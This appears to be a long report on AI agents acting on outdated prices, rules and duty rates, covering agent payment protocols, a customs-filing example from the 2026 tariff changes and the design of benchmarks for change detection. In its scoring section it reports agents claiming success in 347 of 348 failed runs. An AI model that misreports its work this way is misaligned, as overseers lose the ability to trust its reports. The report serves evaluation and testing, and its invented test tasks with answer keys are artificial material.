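Three open protocols now cover purchases by agents. OpenAI and Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) for Instant Checkout. The governing council of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) includes Google, Shopify and Stripe. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, deals with permission to pay and can work inside UCP. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, now hosts AP2's development.

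*Agentic Checkout Protocol*, Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* and Adyen, a payment company, all leave the price to the merchant. *Agentic Checkout Protocol* describes the January 2026 version of ACP, in which the merchant is the system of record and every response returns the authoritative state of the cart. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* links to a later version, dated 17 April 2026. When an agent opens a checkout through Adyen, Adyen asks the merchant's system to check the stock and calculate the total.

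Under UCP's 25 August 2026 release, the latest listed in its *Announcements* (2026), the platform may not replace the merchant's total with its own, and neither side may reinterpret a quantity without disclosing the change. In one example from the specification, a platform with old data orders 2.75 pounds of fasteners from a supplier that now sells by the kilogram. The supplier may convert the order to 1.25 kg and attach a warning, or it may refuse the order, but it may not treat the quantity as 2.75 kg, which would more than double the order.

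How long a price holds is less clear. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, a checkout expires six hours after it is created unless the merchant sets another time. Chipp's *Agentic Commerce* shows an ACP checkout that expires after one hour. These limits apply to the checkout session and don't necessarily guarantee the price for that long.

When UCP is combined with AP2, the merchant signs the checkout, including its items and prices. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the merchant signals by signing that it will fulfil the order. But when the agent completes the purchase, the merchant must confirm that the checkout the user approved matches the latest one. The merchant can therefore replace a signed checkout with one at a new price, after which the user's earlier approval no longer works.

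The protocols also differ in how the user authorises a purchase. In UCP without AP2, the user has to finish the purchase on a trusted screen. In ACP, a payment token can limit the merchant, amount, currency and period, as in an example from the developer guide *ACP*. Under AP2, a user who is present approves one exact checkout. Ordinary code has to display the checkout, so the user sees the merchant's terms rather than a model's summary of them.

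A user who is away can instead approve limits in advance. In AP2's example, the user permits the agent to buy one named pair of shoes from one shop for up to $200 within an hour. The agent finds them for $199, and the merchant's signed checkout lists "30-day returns". AP2's standard limits cover merchants, items, amounts, dates and payment methods, but not return terms. If the shop cut its return window to 14 days before the agent bought the shoes, the purchase would still pass every check.

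Developers may define further limits, such as a minimum return period. A merchant whose software doesn't recognise a limit has to treat it as unmet, and can then ask for the user's direct approval. This is safer than ignoring the limit, but the agent will often have to interrupt the user until merchants adopt the new limit.

To prevent duplicate purchases, AP2 also bars the agent from using the same advance permission for another checkout until it has a signed receipt rejecting the previous checkout. The developer must keep the language model from altering these receipts. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but the protocol doesn't require them to.

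Hotel bookings show why the merchant's final comparison matters. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* for hotels, Google promises to check price and availability live before it enables the "Book" button. If a guest leaves the page open for ten minutes before clicking, that check is ten minutes old, so the hotel's system still needs to check both when the booking arrives.

### What to do when a check fails

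When the airline refuses, the agent should compare the new offer with what the traveller approved. Depending on the difference, it can proceed, ask again, wait or stop.

| What the agent learns | What it does |
|---|---|
| The fare is €246 and the terms are unchanged | Pays, because the approval allows up to €250 |
| The fare is €262 and the terms are unchanged | Asks: "The fare has risen by €22 to €262. Everything else is the same. Book it?" |
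| The fare is €238 but no longer includes a suitcase | Asks, because the lower price comes with worse terms |
| Another buyer has a temporary hold on the last seat | Waits until a set time, then looks again |
| The airline has cancelled the flight | Stops and reports that it has bought nothing |

The agent's question should highlight the change, because a traveller who sees the full booking summary again may assume it is the one they have already approved. If the traveller agrees, the agent has to book the exact offer in the question, with its new version number, because the fare can change again while the traveller is deciding.

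Retries also need a limit. In the DYN-WEB cases with one-time codes, an agent that spent longer planning than the code was valid could keep failing and requesting new codes indefinitely. A fare that changes every few minutes can cause a similar loop. After two refusals, the agent should request a hold, ask the traveller for a higher price limit or give up.

Under UCP, the merchant's error message shows whether the platform can fix a problem itself or has to bring in the buyer. The platform should fix what it can first, so that the buyer doesn't have to return several times. But a merchant can also require the buyer's review for reasons the agent can't predict. *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, describes a checkout that passed validation but that the agent wasn't allowed to complete. The merchants' published profiles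 didn't show which ones would permit it. An agent that relies on a price lasting only a few minutes should therefore expect that a person may have to finish the purchase.

### When an earlier approval still counts

An approval covers the terms the person saw and any limits they set. It still counts if the item and seller are the same, the terms are no worse, the price is within the limit and the approval hasn't expired. Software can check these conditions only if it saved the terms with the approval. The shoe shop manager's approval of 31 March, for example, still covers boots bought on 25 March and returned on 20 April, but not boots bought on 3 April.

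The reason for the purchase must also still exist. If the client cancels the meeting at 10:05, the airline's checks will all still pass because the fare, seat and terms haven't changed. Only the firm can check its own calendar, and it must do so just before paying.

Asking people to confirm every change takes time, and those who confirm many trivial changes will probably read the important ones less closely. A strict version check would send about 17 of every 1,000 bookings back to the traveller, given a six-minute gap and a fare that changes every six hours on average.

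A preset limit avoids most of these interruptions. As with a re-check, asking is worthwhile when the expected benefit outweighs the downside. The expected benefit of asking is the chance that the person declines, multiplied by what declining would save.

Suppose that asking costs €2.50 in staff time, that one traveller in five would decline, and that declining would save the whole increase because another flight is still available at €240. Asking about a €6 increase saves €1.20 on average, so the agent should pay without asking. Asking about a €22 increase saves €4.40, so the agent should ask. The break-even point is €12.50, so the firm's €10 margin is reasonable. A traveller spending their own money may prefer a lower limit, and the agent should always ask about some changes, such as the loss of a refund right.

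### When the source is wrong or has no version number

A matching version number proves that the agent's copy is the same as the source, but not that the source is right. If the airline forgets to load a new baggage rule into its booking system, the agent and the system will both use the old one. If the shoe shop's staff never create RET-2, the payment system will keep approving refunds under RET-1. Somebody has to compare the source with the decision it is supposed to record. For example, the policy's owner could check the live system on the day a change takes effect.

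The condition also has to reach the system that makes the decision. A travel site that copies fares every hour can confirm at 10:06 that its copy is still version 7, even though the airline changed the fare at 10:05. Confirming that each value is new is also not enough, because new values can be wrong in combination. At Aave, comparing the resulting cap with the current rate would have caught the half-completed update.

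Many sources offer no version number, quote or hold. An agent can still save the price and terms it read, check the source again immediately before paying, and stop if either has changed. It can also pay with a card limited to the approved amount, which works without the seller's cooperation but guards only against a higher price. If the potential loss is large, the firm can choose a refundable fare or have an employee get written confirmation of the price before the agent pays.

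## Worked example: customs filings when duty rates change

An importer owes whatever duty applies when the goods enter the United States, and can't ask customs to quote or hold a rate in advance. In 2026, the additional duty on most goods from Vietnam changed twice in five months. The rules, dates and refund totals in this example are real, but the licensed customs broker, its AI agent and the agent's filings and errors are invented.

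The agent prepares import declarations, called entries, for shipments of ceramic tableware from Vietnam, each worth $100,000. The duty amounts in this example exclude the ordinary duty on tableware, which is also due.

### The rates for Vietnam in 2026

In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. An order of April 2025 set a rate of 46% for Vietnam, but a later one cut it to 20% for goods entered from 7 August, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). For those goods, an agent that found only the April order would have calculated more than double the correct duty.

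On Friday 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't authorise tariffs. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) named the case in a message to filers, *Supreme Court of the United States (SCOTUS) Judgment* (2026), but gave no new instructions, so for a short time the authoritative source contained no guidance on what to file. A later CBP message, *Ending Collection of International Emergency Economic Powers Act Duties* (2026), ended the emergency duty for goods entered from 00:00 on Tuesday 24 February.

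A 10% surcharge on goods from every country took effect at 12:01 a.m. on 24 February 2026, with some exemptions listed in CBP's *Imposing Temporary Section 122 Duties* (2026). Its legal basis, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, allows a surcharge of at most 15% for at most 150 days unless Congress extends the period (EY, 2026). The 150 days ran out at 12:01 a.m. on 24 July.

At that moment, replacement duties took effect for sixty economies, following an investigation into forced labour under section 301 of the same Act. The rate for Vietnam is 12.5%, according to CBP's *GUIDANCE* (2026). The US Trade Representative had announced the duties only the day before, so a rate table updated weekly could have been out of date for days.

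The 12.5% rate still applied in early December. On 25 November the US Trade Representative's office proposed action against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). Vietnam's rate could reach 35%, or 20% if it signs a trade agreement, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). The proposal is not in effect, and comments close on 5 January 2027. The proposed rates already account for the existing duty, so an agent that added 35% to 12.5% would be wrong even if the proposal took effect.

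| Date of entry in 2026 | Additional duty rate | Duty on $100,000 | Duty if a ship was already carrying the goods when the rate changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 23 February | 20% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 24 to 27 February | 10% | $10,000 | $0 |
| 28 February to 23 July | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 24 to 27 July | 12.5% | $12,500 | $0 |
| From 28 July | 12.5% | $12,500 | $12,500 |

The zeros come from exemptions for goods in transit. Each new duty exempted goods loaded onto a ship before the change, provided they entered within four days. The old duty had ended by then, so neither duty applied to these goods. The voyage from Vietnam takes weeks, so nearly every container that arrived in those four days would have qualified. The exemptions refer to goods loaded onto a vessel, so a shipment flown in on 25 February would presumably have incurred the full $10,000.

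A different in-transit rule, from August 2025, let goods already at sea keep an earlier 10% rate. They had until 5 October, almost two months, to enter, according to the tariff line reproduced in Base's *HTS 9903.02.69*. An agent that applied that window in 2026 would claim relief for containers that arrived weeks too late.

### Which date decides the rate

Under eCFR's *§ 152.12 Applicable rates of duty*, the rate is generally the one in effect on the date of entry, or on the date the goods leave a customs warehouse for sale. The rate doesn't depend on when the importer ordered the tableware or when the agent prepared the paperwork. The loading date matters only for the in-transit exemption.

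Even US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has mistaken the date of an edit for the date of entry. In a case described by International Trade Today (2023), the importer Structured Cable filed an entry that CBP's system accepted on 25 July 2018, four weeks before a new 25% duty began. CBP modified the filing twice in August and each time changed the date of entry to the date of the modification. The second modification came two days after the duty began, so CBP charged the duty. CBP's headquarters later ruled that the date of entry depends on the acceptance of the initial filing and the shipment's arrival. A log therefore needs separate fields for the time of entry and the time of the latest edit.

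The duty rate can depend on how goods are stored. Suppose two importers receive the same tableware in March and sell it in August. One keeps it in a customs warehouse and owes 12.5%, because LegalFix's *§ 141.69* applies the rate in force on the day the goods are withdrawn. The other puts it in a foreign trade zone, an area treated as outside US customs territory for duty purposes. CBP's surcharge notice fixes the rate for such goods on the day they enter the zone, so the second importer appears to owe only 10%.

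A program that chooses which rule applies also has to handle times precisely. CBP's July notice starts the new duty at 12:01 a.m. "eastern standard time", but the eastern states use daylight time in July. Taken literally, the notice starts the duty at 1:01 a.m. local time, an hour after the surcharge ended. The Federal Register notice, quoted by EY (2026), uses "eastern time", which leaves no gap.

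The type of goods can matter more than any of these dates. A container of books would have owed neither the surcharge nor the July duty, because both exempt informational materials. The two exemptions have different codes, though, so an agent that copied the code from a March filing into an August one would reach the correct result but cite an expired rule.

### One filing from start to finish

Suppose a ship loaded a container of tableware in Haiphong on 3 February and is due in Oakland on 27 February. The broker's agent starts work two days before arrival:

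1. Ordinary code takes the country, the expected time of entry and the loading date, and selects the matching rule from a table built only from official notices.
2. The agent records the rule, its source, the period it covers and the version of the table.
3. Code multiplies the value of the goods by the rate.
4. Just before submission, the agent checks CBP's messages for anything newer, checks the ship's position and runs the first three steps again.
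5. A licensed employee approves the entry, the agent submits it, and the log records the time of entry that CBP accepts.

News reports never change the table. At most, they prompt a member of staff to look for the official notice.

In this case, the fourth step makes a difference because the ship is a day late.

| Logged field | Draft of 25 February | Entry filed on 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| **Loaded** | 3 February | 3 February |
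| **Time of entry** | 27 February, expected | 28 February, 9:40 a.m. |
| **Rule** | In-transit exemption | 10% surcharge |
| **Tariff code** | 9903.03.02 | 9903.03.01 |
| **Source** | CBP message 67844987 | CBP message 67844987 |
| **Rule covers entries until** | 28 February, 12:01 a.m. | 24 July, 12:01 a.m. |
| **Version of rule table** | 5 | 5 |
| **Source last read** | 25 February, 2:10 p.m. | 28 February, 9:35 a.m. |
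| **Additional duty** | $0 | $10,000 |
| **Outcome** | Not submitted | Accepted |

The answers in the two columns come from the same notice, with no rule change between them. An agent that checked only whether the notice was still current would have filed the wrong answer.

### Trusting the news or last week's table

One less careful agent takes the rate from the latest news item it can find, and another uses a rate table saved a week earlier.

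| Date of entry | Duty CBP required | Newest news item found | Agent that trusts the news | Agent that trusts last week's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | $20,000 | Court strikes down the tariffs | $0 | $20,000 |
| 2 March | $10,000 | The replacement tariff is 15% | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| 29 July | $12,500 | New duty of 12.5% for Vietnam | $12,500 | $10,000 |
| 4 December | $12,500 | Proposed duty of 35% for Vietnam | $35,000 | $12,500 |

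The first agent errs on 21 February because CBP kept collecting the emergency duty for more than three days after the ruling, without giving a reason. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported this on 23 February and described the replacement as "a new, 15% global tariff". The President had said on social media that he meant to raise the rate to 15%, but the proclamation authorised only 10%, as the logistics company Mohawk Global (2026) pointed out at the time. On 6 March, the increase was due that week, according to a headline on a customs broker's page, reproduced above *Section 122 Implementation CSMS* (Walczyk, 2026). The surcharge was still 10% in July, when it was about to expire, according to ABC News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026).

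A plausibility check would not have caught the 15% figure, because it came from the President and was the highest rate that section 122 allows.

The second agent's mistake on 2 March is easier to notice because CBP had deactivated the tariff codes for the emergency duties, so a filing with the old code should be rejected. But the agent might respond by deleting the code and submitting the entry with no additional duty, which would turn a $10,000 overpayment into a $10,000 underpayment. After a rejection, the agent should look up the rule again before it changes the filing.

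Updating the table quickly is also risky because, as with Aave's price limit, applying half of an update can be worse than applying none of it. CBP published its message ending the emergency duties on 23 February and the detailed filing instructions for the surcharge on 24 February, according to Thomson Reuters' *Customer notice* (2026) to users of its customs software. A broker that acted on the first message alone would have had a table with no additional duty.

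### Finding and correcting past filings

Now suppose that in July the broker loads the new 12.5% rate as version 7 of its table but forgets the new in-transit exemption. The only such exemption in the table is the one that ended in February, so the agent charges 12.5% on everything. CBP accepts the entries, because the code is valid and importers don't have to claim an exemption. On 10 August a client asks about its bill, and the broker discovers the omission.

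The first job is to stop the agent and load the missing rule. Then the broker searches the log:

```
find accepted entries where
    table_version = 7
    and entered >= 24 July 2026, 12:01 a.m.
    and entered <  28 July 2026, 12:01 a.m.
    and loaded onto a ship before 24 July 2026, 12:01 a.m.
```

The agent filed 31 such entries for Vietnamese tableware in those four days. The log shows that the goods for 28 of them were loaded onto ships in time, while the goods for the other three came by air. The 28 importers overpaid $12,500 each, $350,000 in total. If the log had recorded only the rule and the amount, the broker would have had to request shipping documents for all 31 entries. The exemption covers all sixty economies, so the broker should not limit the search to Vietnam.

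How the broker corrects an entry depends on whether CBP has "liquidated" it, meaning made its final calculation of the duty. Before liquidation, the broker can amend the entry electronically with a post-summary correction. Afterwards, an importer who disagrees with the amount has to protest, as Structured Cable did. The broker should sort the 28 entries by their amendment deadlines and start with the earliest. It should take those deadlines from CBP's current rules, because a 2026 CBP notice changed the correction procedure itself.

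Under the same notice, when an amendment increases the duty, CBP won't accept interest on the extra amount until it liquidates the entry, and it then sends a bill if necessary. An importer who paid $2,500 too little should expect to make a second payment, for the interest, months later.

Each correction goes into the log as a new row linked to the original, which stays unchanged.

### Refunds of the emergency duties

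The broker can also use the same log to find entries on which the agent made no mistake. Before 24 February, the agent charged 20% because CBP required it, but the duty was unlawful. The broker searches for every entry filed under the emergency rule and sorts the results by liquidation status, which determines how an importer can get the money back.

On 20 April, CBP opened an online system for importers or their brokers to claim refunds (Steptoe, 2026). The first phase covered entries that CBP had not yet liquidated and those still within a 90-day period in which it can revise the liquidation (Mondaq, 2026). It excluded entries with open protests or some other complications (EY, 2026). Importers could not at first claim refunds on older entries, which CBP calls "finally liquidated".

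That changed in July, when the trade court ordered CBP to recalculate such entries for importers who had sued. Morgan Lewis' *Reliquidation and Relief* (2026) reports about 3,700 related lawsuits. The government's appeal over importers who hadn't sued was still pending at that time, according to National Law Review's *Court Clears Path for Litigant Importers to Recover IEEPA Duties* (2026). Freight Right's *Court Certifies Class Action for IEEPA Tariff Refunds* (2026) reports that by October the court had certified a class action that could widen access to refunds.

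The note "finally liquidated, no refund available" was therefore accurate in April but may have been wrong by August. The broker should store the reason and date with every entry it sets aside, and review those entries whenever the court or CBP changes the procedure. It should keep the surcharge entries equally easy to find, because 24 states sued over that duty in March.

The official figures show how many past actions one rule change can affect, although they cover all importers and almost none of the filings involved AI agents. *Tariff Refund Mechanism Takes Shape After Supreme Court’s IEEPA Ruling* (Allen, Egan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 330,000 importers had paid about $165 billion in emergency duties on over 53 million entries. That averages about 160 entries per importer and $3,100 per entry. CBP estimated that automating the refunds would save 4 million staff hours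 (EY, 2026), or about four and a half minutes per entry.

By 26 April, six days after the system opened, CBP had accepted 11,222,927 entries and was processing refunds on about 1.74 million of them, according to MLex's *Nearly 2 million entries in IEEPA refund process* (2026). By 31 July, more than five months after the ruling, it had paid back around $100 billion including interest, according to Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). That is at most three-fifths of the total. A third phase opened on 6 October, and CBP cleared nearly 16 million more imports in just over two weeks, according to Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase*.

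### Who may run the agent

The fictional agent works for a licensed broker because US law restricts who may prepare customs entries for other people. CBP applied that restriction to AI tools in a ruling dated 16 January 2026, which became public some weeks later. The ruling concerned an unnamed foreign company that ran an online platform for importers and had no broker's licence.

CBP decided that the company could connect importers with brokers but could not offer much of its automation without a licence. One tool scanned shipping documents and filled in the details needed for an entry. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) explains that the law counts preparing any part of a document meant for CBP as "customs business", which requires a licence. Diaz and Pirson (2026) quote CBP's ruling that an unlicensed company "cannot decide what data should appear on an entry", whether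 a person or a program extracts the data. CBP had reached the same view of document scanning in 2009.

The platform also had an AI tool that suggested tariff codes from a description of the goods. The ruling allows the tool to suggest up to six digits, but not the full eight or ten to customers who file through a broker on the same platform, because that directs how the entry is prepared. In *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, Finn (2026) reads the ruling as leaving some room for a more detailed tool if it gives only general guidance, has no link to brokers' services and carries a meaningful disclaimer.

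Six digits are often too few to calculate a duty. For example, the surcharge exempted coconut water under the eight-digit code 2009.89.70, so a tool that stopped at 2009.89 couldn't determine whether the exemption applied. An unlicensed vendor can alert its customers that a rate has changed, but it probably can't work out the new duty for a particular shipment and put it on the entry. It probably can't prepare the corrections either, even if its own software caused the error, since a correction is also a document meant for CBP.

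Diaz and Pirson conclude that AI "cannot replace U.S. brokers" in administrative or analytical work. Their conclusion goes further than the facts of the case, which involved an unlicensed company working for others. The ruling doesn't stop a licensed broker from using an agent that its own staff run and supervise. A broker that hires an outside company to run the agent is in a weaker position. The 2009 ruling that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe concerned an unlicensed contractor that would have extracted entry data, and CBP later objected to a broker's plan for a similar arrangement.

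## Testing whether an agent notices that information has changed

Before releasing an agent, a customs broker can test whether it would miss a new rule by giving it practice filings in which a rule changes. The best-known agent tests can't measure this, because their rules stay the same throughout each task.

### What existing tests cover

The τ-bench family comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. In each task of *τ-bench* (2024), a language model plays a customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. The customer's hidden instructions and the policy together allow only one outcome. A program can therefore score the agent by comparing the final database with the expected one and checking whether the agent gave the customer any answers they needed. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same structure in a later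 version, τ²-bench.

The newest version, τ³-bench, came out on 18 March 2026, according to Sierra. It adds voice calls and banking tasks. In the banking tasks, by Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), the agent must find the rules itself among 698 documents. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* reports that the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of these tasks. Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* now ranks Qwen3.8 Max first, at 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. On the older, easier tasks, the best text agents reach about 85%.

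Sierra presents the banking tasks in τ³-bench as a test of "evolving" knowledge bases, but Devanathan and colleagues count such customer service tests among those that use a single snapshot of policy. A high τ³-bench score therefore shows that an agent can find and apply a rule, but not that it would notice if the rule were replaced. Devanathan and colleagues' own Context2Agent Bench separates new, changed and unchanged rules, though it changes them only between stages.

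Gaia2, a test from Meta, simulates a world that changes while the agent works. *ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying software, reports 1,120 scenarios in which time runs continuously and events can change the data in apps such as email and shopping. In *Gaia2* (2026), GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, a model now well out of date, had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on time-sensitive tasks. The overall score also covers ambiguous requests and cooperation with other agents, so it doesn't measure how often an agent acted on an old value.

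Several tests from 2026 come closer to measuring whether an agent notices a change. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 227 tasks in which something disrupts the agent's plan, such as a change in ticket prices while it is buying the cheapest flight. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of the tasks. One of three recurring errors was carrying on as if nothing had changed, but an agent could also notice the change and then fail because it planned badly.

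*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) changes a passage of text immediately after the agent has read it, but scores only the agent's answer to a question. The memory tests STALE and StaleBench also score answers. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), one run starts with the final information and a paired run receives an explicit correction later, which tests whether an agent uses a correction but not whether it finds one.

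### The closest existing test

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested agents on workflows in which a value changes after the agent reads it but before the agent acts on it. In one workflow, the agent books a clinic appointment, and the clinic moves the session to another location after the agent has seen the original one. In the other, the agent approves an insurance claim, and the payment limit changes before the agent calculates the amount. The agent can reopen the source page at any time.

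The change happened in every run below. The runs differed only in what the agent saw at the final step.

| Model and task | Nothing extra | Reminder and link to the source | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, clinic | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5, insurance | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, insurance | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, insurance | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

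Opus 5 reread the insurance policy unprompted in all ten runs, but in the clinic task it followed the supplied link in only one of 16 runs. The insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at approval, and the clinic instructions had no equivalent phrase. That phrase may explain much of the difference, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

Displaying the current value also saved the agent from navigating back to the source. This may explain part of the benefit, since the agent had at most 48 actions for the clinic task. The study included only three or four control runs per model and task in which the relevant value stayed the same, which is too few to estimate how often an agent checks or stops unnecessarily.

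### Five versions of each task

A company can build a more complete test by writing each task in five versions that differ only in what happens to one piece of information:

1. **Unchanged.** The old value still applies.
2. **Changed before the task.** The agent's stored copy is out of date from the start.
3. **Changed during the task.** The agent reads the old value, which then changes before the commitment.
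4. **Announced but not yet in force.** A new value exists but doesn't apply to this case.
5. **Changed, then reversed.** The original value applies again.

An agent that always prefers the newest document will pass the second version and fail the fourth. Without the unchanged version, testers couldn't tell whether the agent failed because of the change or because it couldn't do the task.

A test should also run each change in the opposite direction, because an agent can match the new rule just by following its own default. Xu and colleagues tested agents that had no experience of a service and incomplete documentation for it. The agents succeeded in every run where the service numbered January as month 1, but in only 40% of runs where it numbered January as month 0, because they assumed by default that January was month 1. If a test had only changed the numbering from 0 to 1, the agents would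 have seemed to notice the change.

### A booking, a filing and a refund

The three tasks below use the engineering firm, the customs broker and the shoe shop. All the prices and rules are invented, so the answers can't be in the model's training data.

In the booking test, the agent has to buy a particular flight for a simulated employee at 10:00. It must ask the employee before paying more than €250. Its notes from 09:00 list the fare as €240. It has tools to read its notes and inbox, check the live fare, enter the passenger's name, ask the employee and book. The booking tool charges the current fare, and the employee agrees to any fare that the agent states correctly.

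In the second version, the fare rises to €262 at 09:20 and the inbox contains an alert. In the third, the fare rises after the agent has read it, when the agent enters the passenger's name. In the fourth, the airline announces that the fare will be €262 from 18:00. The fifth has the same alert as the second, but the fare returns to €240 at 09:40, so an agent that trusts the alert will ask the traveller about an increase that no longer exists.

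On 3 June the agent has to file a customs entry for tableware worth $100,000. Its saved rate table, based on notice 1, gives a duty of 8%. The agent can read the table, search official notices, open a notice, save a draft and submit the entry. Each entry must name the notice it relies on. The simulated employee who approves entries never corrects them.

In the second version, notice 2 raises the duty to 11% from 1 June. In the third, notice 2 appears when the agent saves its draft and takes effect at once. In the fourth, notice 2 applies only from 1 July. In the fifth, notice 2 took effect on 1 June, but notice 3 restored the 8% duty from 2 June.

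In a refund test, a customer asks at 11:00 on 5 May to return sandals bought for €80 on 12 April, 23 days earlier. A help-centre article and the returns page both allow 14 days for returns. The agent has tools to look up the order, search the help centre, read the returns page, issue or refuse a refund, and pass the case to staff. Its instructions are to treat the returns page as authoritative and to name, in each decision, the version of the rule it applied.

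In the second version, the returns page changed at 09:00 to allow 30 days for anything bought from 1 April, but the article still gives 14. An agent that relies on the article will refuse a refund the customer is owed, so refusing whenever it is unsure won't help. In the third, the same change happens after the agent has read the page, while it is looking up the order. In the fourth, the page announces 30 days for purchases from 1 June. In the fifth, the shop introduced the 30-day rule at 09:00 and withdrew it at 10:00.

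| Version | Booking | Filing | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | One ticket at €240, no question to the traveller | One entry, $8,000, notice 1 | Refused, original 14-day rule |
| **Changed before** | One ticket at €262, approved at €262 | One entry, $11,000, notice 2 | €80 refunded, 30-day rule |
| **Changed during** | One ticket at €262, approved at €262 | One entry, $11,000, notice 2 | €80 refunded, 30-day rule |
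| **Announced** | One ticket at €240, no question to the traveller | One entry, $8,000, notice 1 | Refused, original 14-day rule |
| **Reversed** | One ticket at €240, no question to the traveller | One entry, $8,000, notice 3 | Refused, restored 14-day rule |

In the reversed filing, an agent that missed both later notices would still calculate the correct amount, $8,000. The notice number in the record shows whether the agent found the restored rule or got the amount right by luck.

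In the third version, the fare must change after the agent first reads it, but early enough for it to read the fare again before paying. If the fare rose at the moment of payment, no agent could pass, because only the airline's system can prevent that error. An agent that enters the passenger's name before it reads the fare won't trigger the change, so the tester should decide in advance how to count such runs. Kadu and colleagues replaced them in the clinic task and counted them as failures in the insurance task.

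### Scoring the records

A program should compare the final records with the table and ignore the agent's closing message. When Xu and colleagues gave agents complete documentation and out-of-date experience, the agents reported that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs.

Checking only the final records can also miss a mistake made during the task. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent that pays out the full $60 breaks the rule, even if a refund restores the balance before the task ends. The benchmark's 50 payment tasks, which mix current and outdated rules, therefore check the history as well as the outcome. Qwen3.8 27B reached the required outcome in 42.0% of runs but followed the rules throughout in only 32.7%. The strongest models tested, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, passed both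 checks in 64.0% and 61.3% of runs, respectively.

In the booking task, the program should check that the traveller's approval came before the payment. Otherwise, an agent that paid €262 and asked afterwards could leave the same ticket and approval in the records as one that asked first.

Before running a model, evaluators should check the test with two simple scripts. The first rereads the source before every commitment and should pass all five versions. The second acts on the stored copy and should fail both changed versions. If it passes either one, the task doesn't test whether an agent notices the change. Hui and colleagues similarly kept a task only if the original plan failed after the change.

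The scoring program should also be tested on records with deliberate errors, because even a carefully built scorer can make mistakes. Kadu and colleagues found 11 faults in their own software during development, seven of which had already affected the scoring of a model's run. In a later trial, another company's AI agent designed 39 corrupted records. The scoring system caught 25, compared with four for simple log checks, but accepted 12 as clean. The researchers dispute some of the expected answers.

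### Two error rates

The main results are two rates:

stale-action rate = changed cases in which the agent acts on the old version ÷ all changed cases

needless-check rate = unchanged cases in which the agent re-checks or stops without need ÷ all unchanged cases

The changed cases are those in the second and third versions. Results for the announced and reversed versions need to be reported separately, because an agent can fail these versions by applying a new rule too early or pass them by luck.

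The tester has to define "without need" for each task. Reading the live fare once just before paying is sensible even if the fare hasn't changed, so it shouldn't count as unnecessary. Reading it five times should, as should asking the traveller to approve an unchanged €240 fare.

Either rate alone can be misleading. Suppose that 5% of a shop's refund requests involve a changed rule, each mistake costs the shop €40, and each time the agent stops, handling the case takes €4 of staff time. For simplicity, assume that every needless check ends with the agent stopping.

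| | Always stops | Never checks | Checks selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stale-action rate** | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| **Needless-check rate** | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| **Requests the agent completes correctly** | 0% | 95% | 85% |
| **Cost per 1,000 requests** | €4,000 | €2,000 | €770 |

The agent that always stops has a perfect stale-action rate, and the agent that never checks completes the most requests. The selective agent comes second on both measures but costs the shop far less than either of the others. If mistakes were more expensive or staff time were cheaper, always stopping could cost less than never checking, so a company would need its own figures to compare the agents.

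When *ScrambleToolBench* combined changed commands with other difficulties, Claude Sonnet 5's calls to outdated commands rose from 2.33 to 5.32 per task. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer of these calls than before, but only because they gave up on the tasks early.

### Removing clues from the text

In the main test, the old and new versions must read the same except for the details that changed. If the old help-centre article carries the label "outdated", the agent can pass by reading the label.

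Yadav measured the effect by removing the label "OUTDATED" from an earlier memory test. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points for a system that had a language model reorder its search results, by 18 points for one that compared new facts with old ones by similarity, and by only 4 points for Yadav's own system, MemStrata. Yadav describes the fall as "up to 14 points" in the main text but also reports the 18-point fall in the appendix. The size of the effect could differ with other scenarios or larger models, though a stronger model would presumably be at least as good at reading a label.

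Clues can also sit outside the text. Devanathan and colleagues matched the documents containing rules to the background documents in length, formatting and filename patterns. They also reset the modification times of all the airline's files after each update, because coding agents look at such details. In the refund task, the help-centre article shouldn't be the only file with a date from the previous year.

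The agent's history can also prompt it to check its results. When Xu and colleagues wrote an earlier task by hand and included a step that checked the result, agents copied that check and succeeded in 88% of runs after a silent change. When the agents had done the earlier task themselves, they succeeded in 46%. If a test needs a history, the agent should therefore create it by doing earlier tasks.

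Removing clues must not make the task impossible. If two articles differ only in the number of days, the agent has no basis for choosing between them. The refund task is solvable because the instructions name the returns page as the authoritative source, and any start date on that page is part of the rule.

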